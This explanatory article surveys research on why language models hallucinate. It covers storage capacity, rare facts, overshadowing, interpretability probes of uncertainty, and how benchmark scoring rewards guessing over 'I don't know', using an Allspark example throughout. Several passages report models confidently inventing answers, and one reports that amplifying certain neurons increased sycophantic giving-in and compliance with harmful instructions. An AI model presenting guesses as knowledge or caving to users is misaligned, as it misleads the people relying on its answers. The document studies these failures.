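Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information small models store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. Nearly all of these details were random, so the model could not infer them from patterns. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one takes about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200).

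The language models that Allen-Zhu and Li tested stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so one birth date takes up the equivalent of eight parameters. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to one bit per parameter.

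Real training text is much less tidy, so a model may not store the plot of a film even when it seems to have plenty of room for it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on each piece of useful knowledge 100 times, and the models stored 20 times less of it when the training text included seven tokens of junk for every useful one. Putting a special token before the useful text, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

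Li cites a 2025 estimate that GPT-style models can store 3.6 bits per parameter, and tests whether newer models know more for their size. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest include questions about the research fields of computer scientists with few citations. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Among models of the same size, newer ones gained only 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Progress at the rate seen on reasoning tests would have added 1.29 points a month.

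Small models have therefore improved much more at reasoning than at remembering facts. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill but not an arbitrary fact. Someone who knows that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025 still needs about nine bits of information to identify the year.

The test's design accounts for part of the size trend. Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them. The models were mostly in order of size, and Li dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The score also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it understates what cautious models know.

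### Sharp errors from limited memory

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates two causes of error. The first, which the singleton rate concerns, is that a fact is missing from the training data. The second is that the fact is in the data but the model lacks the memory to store it accurately. The paper studies the second cause with N questions, each with an answer picked at random from K options. Perfect recall takes N × log₂ K bits, or about 8.5 bits for each birthday in a 365-day year.

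With half that memory, a model could store half the birthdays exactly and guess the rest, getting about 50% wrong. The lowest possible error rate, by a standard formula from information theory, is about 39%, and a model can approach it by storing all the birthdays unreliably. This broad but imprecise memory is better if only the number of right answers matters, but if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, it is better to store half the birthdays exactly and say "I don't know" to the rest.

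Guo and Li (2026) reach a stronger conclusion about facts that follow no pattern in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They compare a model to a Bloom filter, a compact record that programmers use to check whether an item is in a set. The filter never rejects an item that is in the set but sometimes accepts one that isn't. Limiting false acceptances to one in 100 takes at least 6.6 bits per item, and each further halving of that rate takes one more bit.

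Guo and Li prove that a similar trade-off applies to a model with limited memory. Even with perfect data and training, the best strategy by a mathematical measure of prediction error is to give high confidence to some false claims rather than abstain or forget. That measure may not match what a user wants.

The best-known version of the compression argument comes from the writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web in a 2023 New Yorker essay. A JPEG file saves space by discarding fine detail from a picture. The capacity results support Chiang's basic point that a model keeps an approximation of its training text. But "blurry" is misleading, because viewers can see that a blurred picture is missing detail.

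The essay's photocopier example fits better. The photocopier saved memory by storing one copy of any image patches that looked alike. When a construction firm copied a floor plan, three rooms of different sizes came out labelled with the same area, in crisp print. Writing "Allspark" for "Matrix" is the same kind of error.

The comparison with a compressed file has limits too. Repetition in the training data strongly affects how accurately a language model stores a fact, but a JPEG stores a face no more accurately when the same face appears in thousands of other pictures. A model may also state a fact in reply to one question and miss it in reply to another, while a JPEG looks the same every time someone opens it.

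### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), by Kandpal and colleagues, is the classic study of repetition in training data. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents.

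*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that retrieving a relevant document from the training data and showing it to the model greatly reduces this weakness.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that failure to store rare facts, the usual explanation for Kandpal's result, is no longer the main problem for large models, at least for facts in Wikipedia. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from its articles. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the answer appeared and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To check recall, they asked about the fact without the article.

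GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed, a much wider gap.

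The definitions make recall look worse than storage, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. But the same definitions applied to popular and unpopular facts, so they cannot explain why recall fell so much more for unpopular facts. Li's finding that size still matters is compatible with these results, because many of Li's questions are more obscure than a typical Wikipedia fact.

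When reasoning models reasoned before replying, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Li found that reasoning helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the most obscure ones, as expected if reasoning retrieves stored facts but cannot create missing ones. But when Saeed and Razniewski gave GPT-5-mini a larger reasoning budget for its encyclopedia articles, accuracy fell in all four comparisons because the model added speculative details.

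The 1986 film has its own Wikipedia article, so a large model has probably stored the Matrix's role in it. If such a model names the Allspark instead, the cause is more likely failed recall than a missing fact.

### Facts learned in one direction

Recall can also depend on the order in which the training text presents a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models further on statements about invented celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), one group of statements always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the description, a model was then no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

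In later controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models could handle inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of", and that reversal failures came mainly from word order in training. Training on both orders nearly eliminated the difference, but models trained this way may simply store each fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that successful models form a single representation that works in both directions.

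Large commercial models show a milder form of the problem. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the order the article gave them and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, none of the models did worse on the reverse ones, so the models could pick out answers that they had failed to produce.

The reversal curse alone is unlikely to explain the Allspark claim. Some descriptions of the 1986 film start with the film and others with the Matrix, so a model's training data probably contains the fact in both orders.

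### Knowledge overshadowing

Both of the previous explanations treat a fact in isolation. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how facts compete. In their opening example, a model is asked for a famous singer in North Korea and names Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. The answer fits "famous" and "North Korea" so well that the model in effect ignores "singer".

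To measure this, they use two groups of training statements with the same wording, X, except for one detail. In the common group, detail a leads to answer A. In the rarer group, detail b leads to answer B. Overshadowing occurs when the model sees X with detail b and still answers A. The relative hallucination rate compares how often this happens with how often the model gives A correctly:

R = P(A | X, b) / P(A | X, a)

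A rate of zero means the model never carries the common answer over, and a rate of one means it responds to b exactly as it does to a.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements and varied three things:

- **Popularity, P:** the number of common statements for each rare one, from 2 to 100.
- **Length, L:** the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number in the distinguishing detail. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens and "singer" is one of them, so L is 7.
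- **Model size, S:** the number of parameters.

Each had the same kind of effect. For popularity, the law is:

R = α log(P / P_c)

The constants α and P_c come from fitting the data. Because the law is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of common statements per rare one raises R by the same amount, so going from 5 to 10 has the same effect as going from 50 to 100. The law must eventually break down as this number grows, because it would predict a probability above 1.

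The fitted law also predicted the rate of overshadowing in existing models that the researchers had trained further on everyday language. Its average relative error was 8%, so if the true rate was 50%, a typical prediction would be about four percentage points off.

The length of a prompt can change a commercial model's answer. When a user put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely it was to be alive when the box was opened, GPT-4o answered 0%. When the prompt described the box at greater length but still called the cat "dead", GPT-4o answered 50%, as in the standard thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

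More surprisingly, overshadowing increased with model size. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), found the same across five models. This is consistent with Li's finding that larger models know more, because a model can store more facts and still apply a common one too widely. But the largest model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in the leading chatbots.

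### Choosing between similar scientists

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent commercial models make such mistakes about facts they know. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names, and used software to find the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

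One question describes a prominent theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture, was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Only Witten fits, because Einstein won the prize. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked whether each man had received the Nobel.

The models had no search tool. "Low" and "high" in the table refer to the amount of reasoning, and the two DeepSeek models are the versions without and with reasoning.

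| Model | Wrong choices, all questions | Wrong choices when both separate answers were right | Share of errors where both separate answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
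| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |

DeepSeek's 37.2% error rate is not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. In six of the eight settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly for most of its errors. It had answered both incorrectly for at most 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six settings had no errors.

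A right answer to a yes-or-no question is only weak evidence of knowledge, since a model that guessed would get even two such answers right a quarter of the time. But guessing can't account for most of the results, because GPT-5.2 at its high setting got both answers right for 87% of the questions.

Missing a fact made errors more likely, especially when it was the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist. GPT-5.2 at its high setting chose the wrong scientist 46% of the time when it got only that fact wrong, and 32% of the time when it got only the fact about the right scientist wrong.

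#### Fame and frequency

In all eight settings, models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. For GPT-5.2 at its high setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the pull toward the wrong name comes from specific associations, for example between a scientist and an award or a university.

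The companies keep the models' training data private, so the experiment could not measure how often those associations appear in it. The experiment shows that models fail to use facts they can state separately, but not that frequency is the reason.

#### Everyday choices

Hu and colleagues found similar errors in chatbots' answers to 500 questions that needed no specialist knowledge. Their paper gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. On the 500 questions, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Forgotten facts can't explain these errors, because the prompts contained the decisive information.

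The researchers designed both sets of questions to be misleading, so the results don't show how often models err in ordinary use. Gemini's lead on the scientist questions may also be unreliable because Gemini helped write them.

### A worked example with the Allspark

Suppose a user asks, "What powerful object appears in the 1986 Transformers film?" The probabilities here are invented, and the model is more biased towards the 2007 film than the imaginary model in the first section.

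Without the year, the model favours "Allspark" over "Matrix" by 9 to 1. The year "1986" is evidence for "Matrix", with a strength of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives:

(9 / 1) × (1 / 4) = 9 / 4

"Allspark" therefore gets a probability of 9/13, or about 69%, and "Matrix" gets 4/13, or about 31%. The year shifts the model's probabilities in the right direction, but it is too weak a clue to overcome the common association.

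A second clue could reverse the result. If the user also mentioned Unicron, and that favoured "Matrix" by 5 to 1 independently of the year, the odds of "Allspark" would become 9 to 20 and its probability would fall to 31%.

Hu and colleagues' theory has a similar structure. In its general form, the context can multiply or divide the weight of each association by at most a factor of B. The common association stays ahead if its initial advantage is greater than B². With B = 2, the threshold is 4, so the Allspark stays ahead with its advantage of 9.

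Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that would work in this example. Their method runs the model with and without the neglected detail and compares the probabilities of each answer. Adding "1986" raises "Matrix" from 10% to 31% and lowers "Allspark" from 90% to 69%, so the method picks "Matrix", the answer that the detail made more likely. On their artificial test, the method raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%.

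Overshadowing is only a possible explanation for the Allspark claim. Nobody has measured these odds in a chatbot, and real models may not combine clues by multiplying them. An unlucky draw or a false fan page could also produce the same sentence. A researcher with a model that makes the mistake could test the explanation as Hu and colleagues did, by asking separately whether the Matrix and the Allspark appear in the 1986 film. If the model answered both questions correctly but still named the Allspark in reply to the open question, missing knowledge would be an unlikely cause.

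### An Allspark article written from memory

The LLMpedia project contains a real sample of what a model writes about this subject without sources. Its software started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed the links that GPT-5-mini put in each new article. It reached the article *Allspark* after five links, through an article on the animation company Nelvana.

Saeed and Razniewski found that articles further from the start were harder to verify. Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims they checked in articles one link away, 69% at five links and 56% at six. It never contradicted more than 2%. *LLMPEDIA* describes the main failure as "silence, not error", meaning that Wikipedia usually neither confirms nor contradicts the doubtful claims.

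The table checks 12 of the Allspark article's claims against the films and the history of the name.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It is a cube in the 2007 film | True |
| It is a source of life | True |
| Megatron and Optimus Prime both seek it | True |
| An organisation called Sector 7 contained it | True; this is the agency at the Hoover Dam |
| Steven Spielberg was a producer | True; he was an executive producer |
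| It first appeared in the 2007 film | True of the cube, but the name dates from 1999 |
| Michael Bay created it | Misleading; Bay directed the film, and the name came from *Beast Machines* |
| Megatron is one of its notable users | Misleading for the 2007 film, in which it kills him |
| The series *Transformers: Prime* has "analogous concepts" | Incomplete; the Allspark itself appears in the series' 2013 film, *Predacons Rising* |
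| The films link its origin to the Quintessons | False for the 2007 film, which leaves its origin unknown |
| Unicron is among those who destroy, break or contain it | Backwards in *Predacons Rising*, where its container traps him |
| In comics it can control "nanotechnological swarms" | Too vague to check; the article names no issue |

Most of the true claims would appear in any summary of the 2007 film. The mistakes are in the claims about who made the object, where it came from or what happened to it in other series. The Quintessons are a species from the 1986 film and the original cartoon, so GPT-5-mini seems to have moved a detail from the older story into the newer one, the opposite of what happens in the Allspark claim. Quintessa, a character in a 2017 sequel, may also have influenced the model.

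*Predacons Rising* also complicates the worked example, because its plot connects the Allspark with Unicron's defeat. If a model has learned that plot, mentioning Unicron might favour "Matrix" by less than 5 to 1.

The article gives the right film for the Allspark, but this doesn't show that GPT-5-mini would give the right object for the 1986 film, because the article starts from the object's name while the user's question starts from the film.

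## Whether the model can tell that it does not know

A model that cannot recall which object defeats Unicron could reply "I don't know", but only if its internal activity differs between recalling an answer and guessing one, and that difference affects the reply. Researchers have found such differences in many models. They are clearest when a model has learned almost nothing about the subject, which is unlikely when the subject is a famous film.

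### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, arrives at its replies. They trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features. A feature is a unit that becomes active for something people can recognise, such as Texas or a symptom of an illness. For each prompt, they graphed how the features raised or lowered one another's activity on the way to the next token. Because the graph describes the substitute rather than Claude itself, they tested it by changing the same features in Claude and observing the reply.

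Claude did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining encourages such guesses because some sport is very likely to come next. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it had no definitive record of him.

In the conversation, features related to sport promoted naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology more strongly. The features that activate this group are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so Claude declines by default unless something suppresses that tendency. "Unknown name" features also promote declining, and they too seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

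When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".

### A familiar name and a missing fact

The same mechanism can fail when Claude recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features.

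The researchers changed features in all four cases:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise the "known" features | Claude names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Lower the "known answer" features | Claude sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise the "unknown name" features | Claude still does not decline |
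| A paper by Batson | Raise the "known answer" features | Claude invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Lower the "known" features substantially | Claude eventually declines |

The third result went against expectations, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Karpathy error is a single case, so it can't show how many other errors arise this way.

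This mechanism is a plausible explanation for the Allspark claim. "Transformers" is a very familiar name, so a question about the 1986 film would probably activate the "known" features and suppress the model's tendency to decline, whether or not it could recall the Matrix. The associations described in the previous section would then determine which object it named. If this is right, lowering the "known" features should make the model answer "I don't know" instead of "the Allspark". The model should also decline more often when asked about an obscure cartoon from the same period, even if it could not recall the key object in either case.

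### Features for known and unknown films

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in smaller models, mainly two versions of Google's Gemma 2 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into features, to find features that were active for only one of the two groups.

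The best pair of features worked for all four kinds of name. One feature was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and the other was active on the invented title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

The researchers next asked the conversational version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer nearly all of them, while blocking that feature made it decline far less often. Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

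The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained model, yet their features controlled refusals in the conversational one. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to refusal. The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Some later parts of the network normally move facts from the name's position to the end of the prompt. When the researchers strengthened the feature, those parts took less information from the name, even if it was familiar.

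By this definition, a model can "know" a film and still lack the fact a user wants. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for features that predict wrong answers. The best one had an AUC of 0.73, meaning that it ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one about 73% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This feature was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

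### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. They run the model on many questions, record the list of numbers it computes at one layer and one token, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a weight for each number. In a common form, the probe computes:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the recorded list, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model itself does not change.

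Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. The signal is strongest in the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, a probe of Mistral 7B's conversational version had an AUC of 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the AUC was 0.76. The best method based on token probabilities scored 0.75. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's advantage over token probabilities was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

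The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model had shown no preference for the right answer. The model's internal activity must therefore have contained information about which answer was right that its usual answers did not reflect.

Other probes were trained to classify errors by type. They detected questions on which the model gave many different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.67. A question that the model answers with "the Allspark" in nearly every sample would belong to this harder group.

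#### Transfer between tasks

A probe that detected truth in general should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most results were better than chance, but few were better than those from token probabilities alone. The main exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred to some extent among two sets of general-knowledge questions and one set about film roles, so a probe trained on trivia might help somewhat with the Unicron question.

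Later work gives a more mixed picture. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes of Llama 3.3 70B reached AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. A probe trained on one type of lie scored about 0.28 on other statements, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. But a probe trained on every type at once scored high on all of them. Poor transfer can therefore mean that a probe learned too narrow a signal, even when a more general one exists.

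A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple positive statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. On the same statements with "not" added, probes of layers 4 to 10 classified true ones as false and false ones as true. Probes of the middle layers were much more accurate. An early-layer probe might therefore classify "The Matrix appears in the 1986 film" as true but "The Allspark does not appear in the 1986 film" as false, perhaps because it responds to how well the names fit together.

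### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in individual neurons. They trained classifiers that had to rely on very few neurons, usually less than 0.1% of those in the model. For Gemma 3 27B, classifiers using the chosen neurons identified hallucinated trivia answers with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a non-existent medicine, accuracy was 95.9%. The method was less reliable for Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on invented things was 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

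Amplifying these neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give in when a user disagreed and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues interpret this as over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that is untrue or unsafe. The neurons also predicted errors in the pretrained versions of the models, so post-training did not create them.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two smaller models. They confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict errors, but found that changing them had little effect. Switching off nine such neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The significance test compared the altered model only with the original, so it is uncertain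 whether the one-point difference from random neurons is real. They measured how accurately the models answered questions, so their result does not contradict the findings on over-compliance.

Of the 22 neurons the method selected in Gemma, 19 were closely correlated with neurons it had left out. The neurons selected for biomedical questions did not overlap with those selected for web questions. The selected neurons are better understood as a few of many possible indicators that a model is guessing than as the one place where that information is represented.

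### Errors that resemble recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal signals mostly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can help a model correctly name the city where he taught law, but it can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu".

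To identify such errors, they blocked information about the subject from reaching the end of the prompt. An error counted as associated if the block changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average right answer, and as unassociated otherwise. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Obama was born in Chicago | Brenda Johnston, an obscure name, was born in Portland |
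| Share of answers about the least popular subjects | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular subjects | 14% | 34% |
| AUC of the best probe | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AUC of token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Refusals after training to decline this kind of error | 33% | 82% |

The subject's popularity alone, measured by Wikipedia page views, separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUC of 0.87. Much of a probe's apparent skill at detecting these errors may therefore come from recognising obscure subjects. Training a model to decline unassociated errors did not teach it to distinguish associated errors from right answers. It refused 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of right answers.

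Answering a question about the 1986 film with "the Allspark" looks like an associated error, because the word belongs to the same franchise. But even for the most popular subjects, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones. The result comes from small models completing short sentences, and the researchers did not test models that reason before answering.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives more reason to expect a signal for facts outside a model's knowledge. The signal for familiar facts depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, while for obscure facts it depends more on patterns in the answer the model has written. So after a model writes "the Allspark", that answer might contain clues that were absent when the model finished reading the question.

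### From an internal signal to a reply

A probe that can predict a model's errors does not by itself show that the model "knows it is guessing." Researchers train the probe with an answer key, so it learns which patterns tend to go with mistakes. The model may not use those patterns when it replies.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this gap in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half the test concerned questions without an available answer, for instance because the necessary document was missing. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer with that of the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance:

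Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain)

A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions (average AUC 0.81), but it was still positive for 27% of them. The parts of the network that promote declining tended to act later than those that promote answering, and were often too weak to reverse the result. Moderately amplifying these later parts cut unsupported answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised wrongful refusals from 32% to about 42%.

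A small classifier that read the separate contributions of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ, so some information was evidently lost when the network added the contributions together. But Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, and the Unicron question has an answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats whether a question can be answered and whether the model's answer is right as separate signals, so a method that detects one may not detect the other.

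The best evidence that models use a sense of confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026). They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones and measured GPT-4o's confidence when it had to choose an answer. They then gave it the option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than question difficulty did. When its confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

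Researchers directly altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed this activity towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence. The large effect is less surprising because they derived the direction of the push partly from how close the model was to abstaining. The GPT-4o result does not have this problem, because its confidence measurements came from a test without an option to abstain.

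The prompt in these tests included abstention as a numbered choice and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer. With this prompt, GPT-4o's wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. A user who just asks about the 1986 film doesn't give the model that choice or warning.

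A model may give a wrong answer even when the right one is partly present inside it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined wrong answers by eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A trained probe could pick out the start of the right answer from similar alternatives in 27–31% of these cases, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels. They warn against calling this a belief. Three methods of reading the signal often disagreed about which answers were present, and all three agreed in only 10–16% of cases.

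For some questions, one prompt format led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. Copying internal activity from the successful prompt into the failing one restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases, while copying activity from a different question did so in at most 12%. This supports the idea that some errors come from weak recall, but it does not show that the model registered the weakness as uncertainty.

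Scott Alexander's comparison to a pupil who knowingly guesses fits the Batkin case better than the Allspark one, because Claude has features that respond to unfamiliar names, and changing them changes whether it declines to answer. Those features may not activate for a familiar name. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, citing the poor transfer of probes and the high-certainty errors described earlier. The study that trained one probe on many kinds of statement suggests that this may be too pessimistic for some errors. But if a model learned from a fan page that the Allspark destroys Unicron, repeating the claim would be ordinary recall, and the model's internal activity might contain no sign that the claim was wrong.

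## Why training and testing reward guessing

A model may have some internal signal that it is unsure and still give a specific answer, because many of developers' tests and rewards give no credit for "I don't know". In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the other two invented different names, and none of them answered "I don't know".

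### The arithmetic of guessing

Most tests score a right answer as 1 and everything else as 0. If a guess has a probability q of being right, its expected score is:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

Wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that picked random birthdays for 3,650 strangers would get about ten right and 3,640 wrong. It would still rank above a model that said "I don't know" every time.

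If a wrong answer instead costs L points, as in the alternative scoring suggested for SimpleQA, the expected score of a guess becomes q − (1 − q)L, which is above zero only when:

q > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

The table shows the threshold t for four penalties and how each one affects a guess with an 80% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score of an 80% guess |
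|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. This scale is equivalent to the one with a penalty of three, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing the result by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

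In the earlier worked example, a model gave "Allspark" a probability of 69% and "Matrix" 31%. If it treats those figures as its chances of being right, it should answer "the Allspark" under ordinary accuracy scoring and under a penalty of one, but abstain under a penalty of three. A model that gave "Allspark" 98% should answer under every penalty in the table.

### What the main tests reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, using leaderboards from mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". They included Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a programming test in which an admission of uncertainty scores the same as a faulty repair. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations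 gets 5 or 6.

Test scores affect models because developers use them to choose training data, methods and the version they release. If a change removes many wrong answers but also a few right ones, accuracy falls and the model appears to have got worse. Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, penalise errors, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few specialised tests can outweigh the many that reward guessing. Their review documents the scoring rules but does not measure how strongly developers respond to them.

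### The open-rubric experiment

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a question that states how the test will score wrong answers and abstentions. To compare open rubrics with ordinary scoring, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four models, with and without a check for errors. In the check, the model answers the same question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

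Each table cell gives the result without the check, then with it. The paper reports the scores, and accuracy minus the score under a penalty of one is the approximate share of wrong answers.

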